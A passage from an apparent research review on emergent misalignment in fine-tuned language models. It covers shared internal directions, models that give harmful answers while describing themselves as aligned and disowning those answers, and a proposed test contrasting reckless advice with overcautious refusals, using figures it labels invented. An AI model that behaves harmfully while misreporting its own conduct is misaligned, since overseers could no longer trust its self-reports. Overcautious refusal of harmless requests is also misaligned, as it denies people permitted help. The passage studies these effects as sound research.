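Part of this difference comes from the format of the examples. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Their results therefore conflict less with evidence of shared structure than they seem to. *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, a LessWrong post, attributes 60% to 80% of the similarity between such directions to a shared component and the rest to the particular domain. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five most important attention heads, parts of the model that pass information between words, were the same in every fine-tuned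 model it examined. Together, these results suggest a common core, with a good deal that is specific to each kind of training.

### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

We might also expect a malicious persona to describe itself as malicious. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, and then on correct versions to undo the effect. At each stage, the models rated themselves on six scales, such as good or evil, honest or dishonest, and helpful or unhelpful. The average self-rating, from 0 to 1 where higher is worse, rose from .04 to .53 after the bad examples and fell to .19 after the correct ones.

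Across the 15 model versions (original, misaligned and realigned), self-ratings correlated at .79 with how harmful the models' answers were. But any two measures that rise after bad training and fall after good training will correlate in such a set, so this correlation does not show that a model can report small differences in its own behaviour.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that whether a model's description of itself matches its behavior depends on the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples and asked each version whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI system fitted it better. They also asked each version 350 questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that received at least one harmful answer.

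| Training data | Harmful answers | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and extreme sports advice | 87% to 93% | 96% to 100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The versions in the bottom three rows also tended not to identify their harmful answers as their own. When the researchers showed the insecure-code version one of its own answers beside an alternative, it picked its own 97% of the time if the answer was harmless and 14% of the time if it was very harmful. In every version, the internal directions for harmful behaviour and for a bad self-rating were nearly unrelated. A model can therefore behave badly without describing itself as bad, which fits the poor match between self-descriptions and behaviour in ordinary models.

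Harmful fine-tuning may also simplify how a model represents character in general. Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), had models answer questionnaires while playing various characters. After harmful fine-tuning, the models gave more extreme ratings, and in Qwen3-235B the characters differed along fewer dimensions. If good versus bad is one of the remaining dimensions, such training would strengthen a general factor by blurring the distinctions between traits.

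### Warmth and competence

Researchers can also compare the directions for ordinary traits, without making a model misbehave. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, did this for 385 pairs of opposites in the language model Qwen 2.5-7B. For a pair such as joyful and miserable, they had the model answer everyday scenarios in the manner of each, then subtracted the model's average internal activity for one from its average for the other to get the pair's direction. Pairs that went together in more than 77 million volunteer ratings of fictional characters also tended to have similar directions in the model (*r* = .77).

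The first principal component of the directions explained 37% of the variance and separated traits such as knowledgeable and diligent from their opposites, ignorant and lazy. The second explained 22% and separated traits such as kind and friendly from cruel and unfriendly. Geng and colleagues call these components competence and warmth. They point out that Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues found the same two dimensions in 1968 from people's judgments of how similar trait words are, and called them the intellectual and social good–bad axes.

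Both axes run from good to bad, so the result might seem to support a general factor. But a single good–bad axis would have to lie between them, with clever, kind characters at one end and ignorant, cruel ones at the other. Principal components are uncorrelated, so an axis halfway between two of them explains the average of their variances:

(37% + 22%) ÷ 2 = 29.5%

The diagonal from clever and cruel to ignorant and kind explains exactly as much as the one from clever and kind to ignorant and cruel, so cleverness has no special connection with kindness in this model. The finding comes from one small model, and Geng and colleagues note that the arrangement of the directions does not show that the model uses them when it acts.

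Aneja, Mittal and colleagues tested that in *Intrinsic Guardrails*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They mapped directions for the Big Five, for darker traits such as narcissism, and for behaviour such as sycophancy. The arrangement of these directions changed little after harmful fine-tuning, so the training had not reorganized how the model represented personality. When they removed a direction for "evil", or one for general good and bad, misaligned answers rose above 40%. Strengthening either direction reduced them to below 3%.

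Wang and colleagues found the opposite with the toxic persona, where adding the feature caused harm. This may be because a feature for how villains talk makes a model sound like a villain, whereas a direction that distinguishes good from bad helps it recognize and avoid bad answers. Either way, an evaluative direction affected how the model behaved.

### Disposition, concept or judge

Emergent misalignment could come from a shared disposition, such as recklessness or ill will, that produces many kinds of bad behaviour. This corresponds to the view that the general factor of personality is a real trait. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for it. Two models were fine-tuned on answers written in the style of an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating character, and each character's habits spread to new subjects. The evil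 data caused far more misalignment than incorrect advice, which caused almost none in these models. However, the tone of the evil answers is easy to copy, so this spread is less surprising than the spread of misalignment from training on insecure code.

Alternatively, the model may have learned a concept of a bad answer from text, and fine-tuning may push it towards answers of that kind. Several of Wang and colleagues' ten features fit this explanation well because they concern sarcasm or satire, and one responds to descriptions of "what not to do". Someone giving sarcastic advice has no particular disposition beyond saying the opposite of what is sensible.

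Bad taste provides a better example. Fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also causes emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues found that its direction in Qwen2.5-32B had a cosine of .80 with the direction from bad medical advice. A liking for bad music harms nobody, and what it shares with dangerous medical advice is mainly that people disapprove of both. (People who profess such tastes online may also be trolls, so a contrarian character could explain the result too.)

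If this account is right, evaluation is a cause of the model's behaviour, not an error in measuring it. In the debate about people, critics say the evaluation comes from the rater, whose good opinion of a person affects every answer. In a fine-tuned model, it would be part of the system that produces the answers. The bad behaviours would really occur together, as proponents of a general factor expect, but their common feature would be that people judge them bad, as the critics expect.

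The remaining possibility is that the LLM judge creates the pattern. It might mark an answer down for deception or discrimination when the answer is merely rude. Comparisons with human ratings support this concern. The scores of Li and colleagues' judge correlated at only .60 with a person's, and Domingues and colleagues' two judges agreed with each other (.80, corrected for chance) more than either agreed with the human annotator (about .60). The judges may make the same mistakes, as human raters can when they share an opinion of someone.

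This halo cannot explain the whole effect. The judges in Domingues and colleagues' study scored one answer at a time on one behaviour, so a low opinion of the model could not carry over between answers. Some answers, such as advice to rob a bank, are also plainly harmful without a judge's rating. Vaugrante and colleagues also used fixed rules to score the models' choices between answers such as "honest" and "dishonest", and those choices shifted along with the judged behaviour.

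### Training on reckless advice and testing for overcaution

A disposition and a concept of "bad" should produce different patterns of opposite faults. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on reckless medical advice, such as telling patients to ignore chest pain, and then ask it 100 harmless questions about other subjects. Its answers can be sound, reckless or overcautious, where overcautious means refusing a harmless request or warning people off something safe. The figures below are invented.

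| | Sound | Reckless | Overcautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 90 | 4 | 6 |
| Afterwards, if the model has become reckless | 60 | 38 | 2 |
| Afterwards, if the model gives whatever is bad | 60 | 28 | 12 |

The last two rows would both get a single score of 40 bad answers, but overcaution falls in one and rises in the other. Pettersson used the same logic in a design where people low on the general factor called themselves both "unambitious" and "workaholic". A judge with a generally low opinion of the answers might report overcaution that is not there. To rule out this halo effect, the researchers could use fixed rules to count refusals of harmless requests.

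The reverse experiment would be even more informative. Training on overcautious advice should make a model timid if only a disposition is involved. If the model also began to recommend bank robbery, timidity could not explain it, but general ill will still might, because someone who wishes a patient harm could frighten them out of a treatment they need. Training on faults that hurt nobody, like the bad taste in music, would help to rule out ill will.

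No published study seems to have run this test, although the materials for it exist. *Position* (2025) treats overcautious health answers as a fault in their own right and describes tests of excessive refusal, which use harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. In Domingues and colleagues' study, refusals fell in four models, rose in three and stayed the same in one, with changes between −.063 and +.038. But many of their questions asked for something harmful, so refusing was often right and the changes are a poor measure of overcaution.

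One of their training sets comes closer to the test, because sycophancy and abuse are nearly opposite faults. A model that had learned only to please would be unlikely to insult anyone. Fine-tuning on sycophantic answers shifted the models by an average of .33 across five other behaviours, including abusive language and hostility to humanity. The models ranked in the same order by overall shift and by increase in abusive language. This favours a concept of "bad" over a disposition to please as the explanation. But nearly half of the sycophantic examples were about politics, and some may have agreed with hateful opinions, which could have taught the models abuse more directly.

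Existing data on bad advice cannot settle the question, because they mix reckless advice with overcautious advice. Wang and colleagues' obviously wrong health answers include telling someone never to see a doctor. Li and colleagues print an example from a widely used set of bad medical advice in which the assistant wrongly tells a blood donor to avoid new exercise and all supplements for at least six months. Researchers could separate the reckless examples from the overcautious ones and fine-tune one copy of a model on each group.
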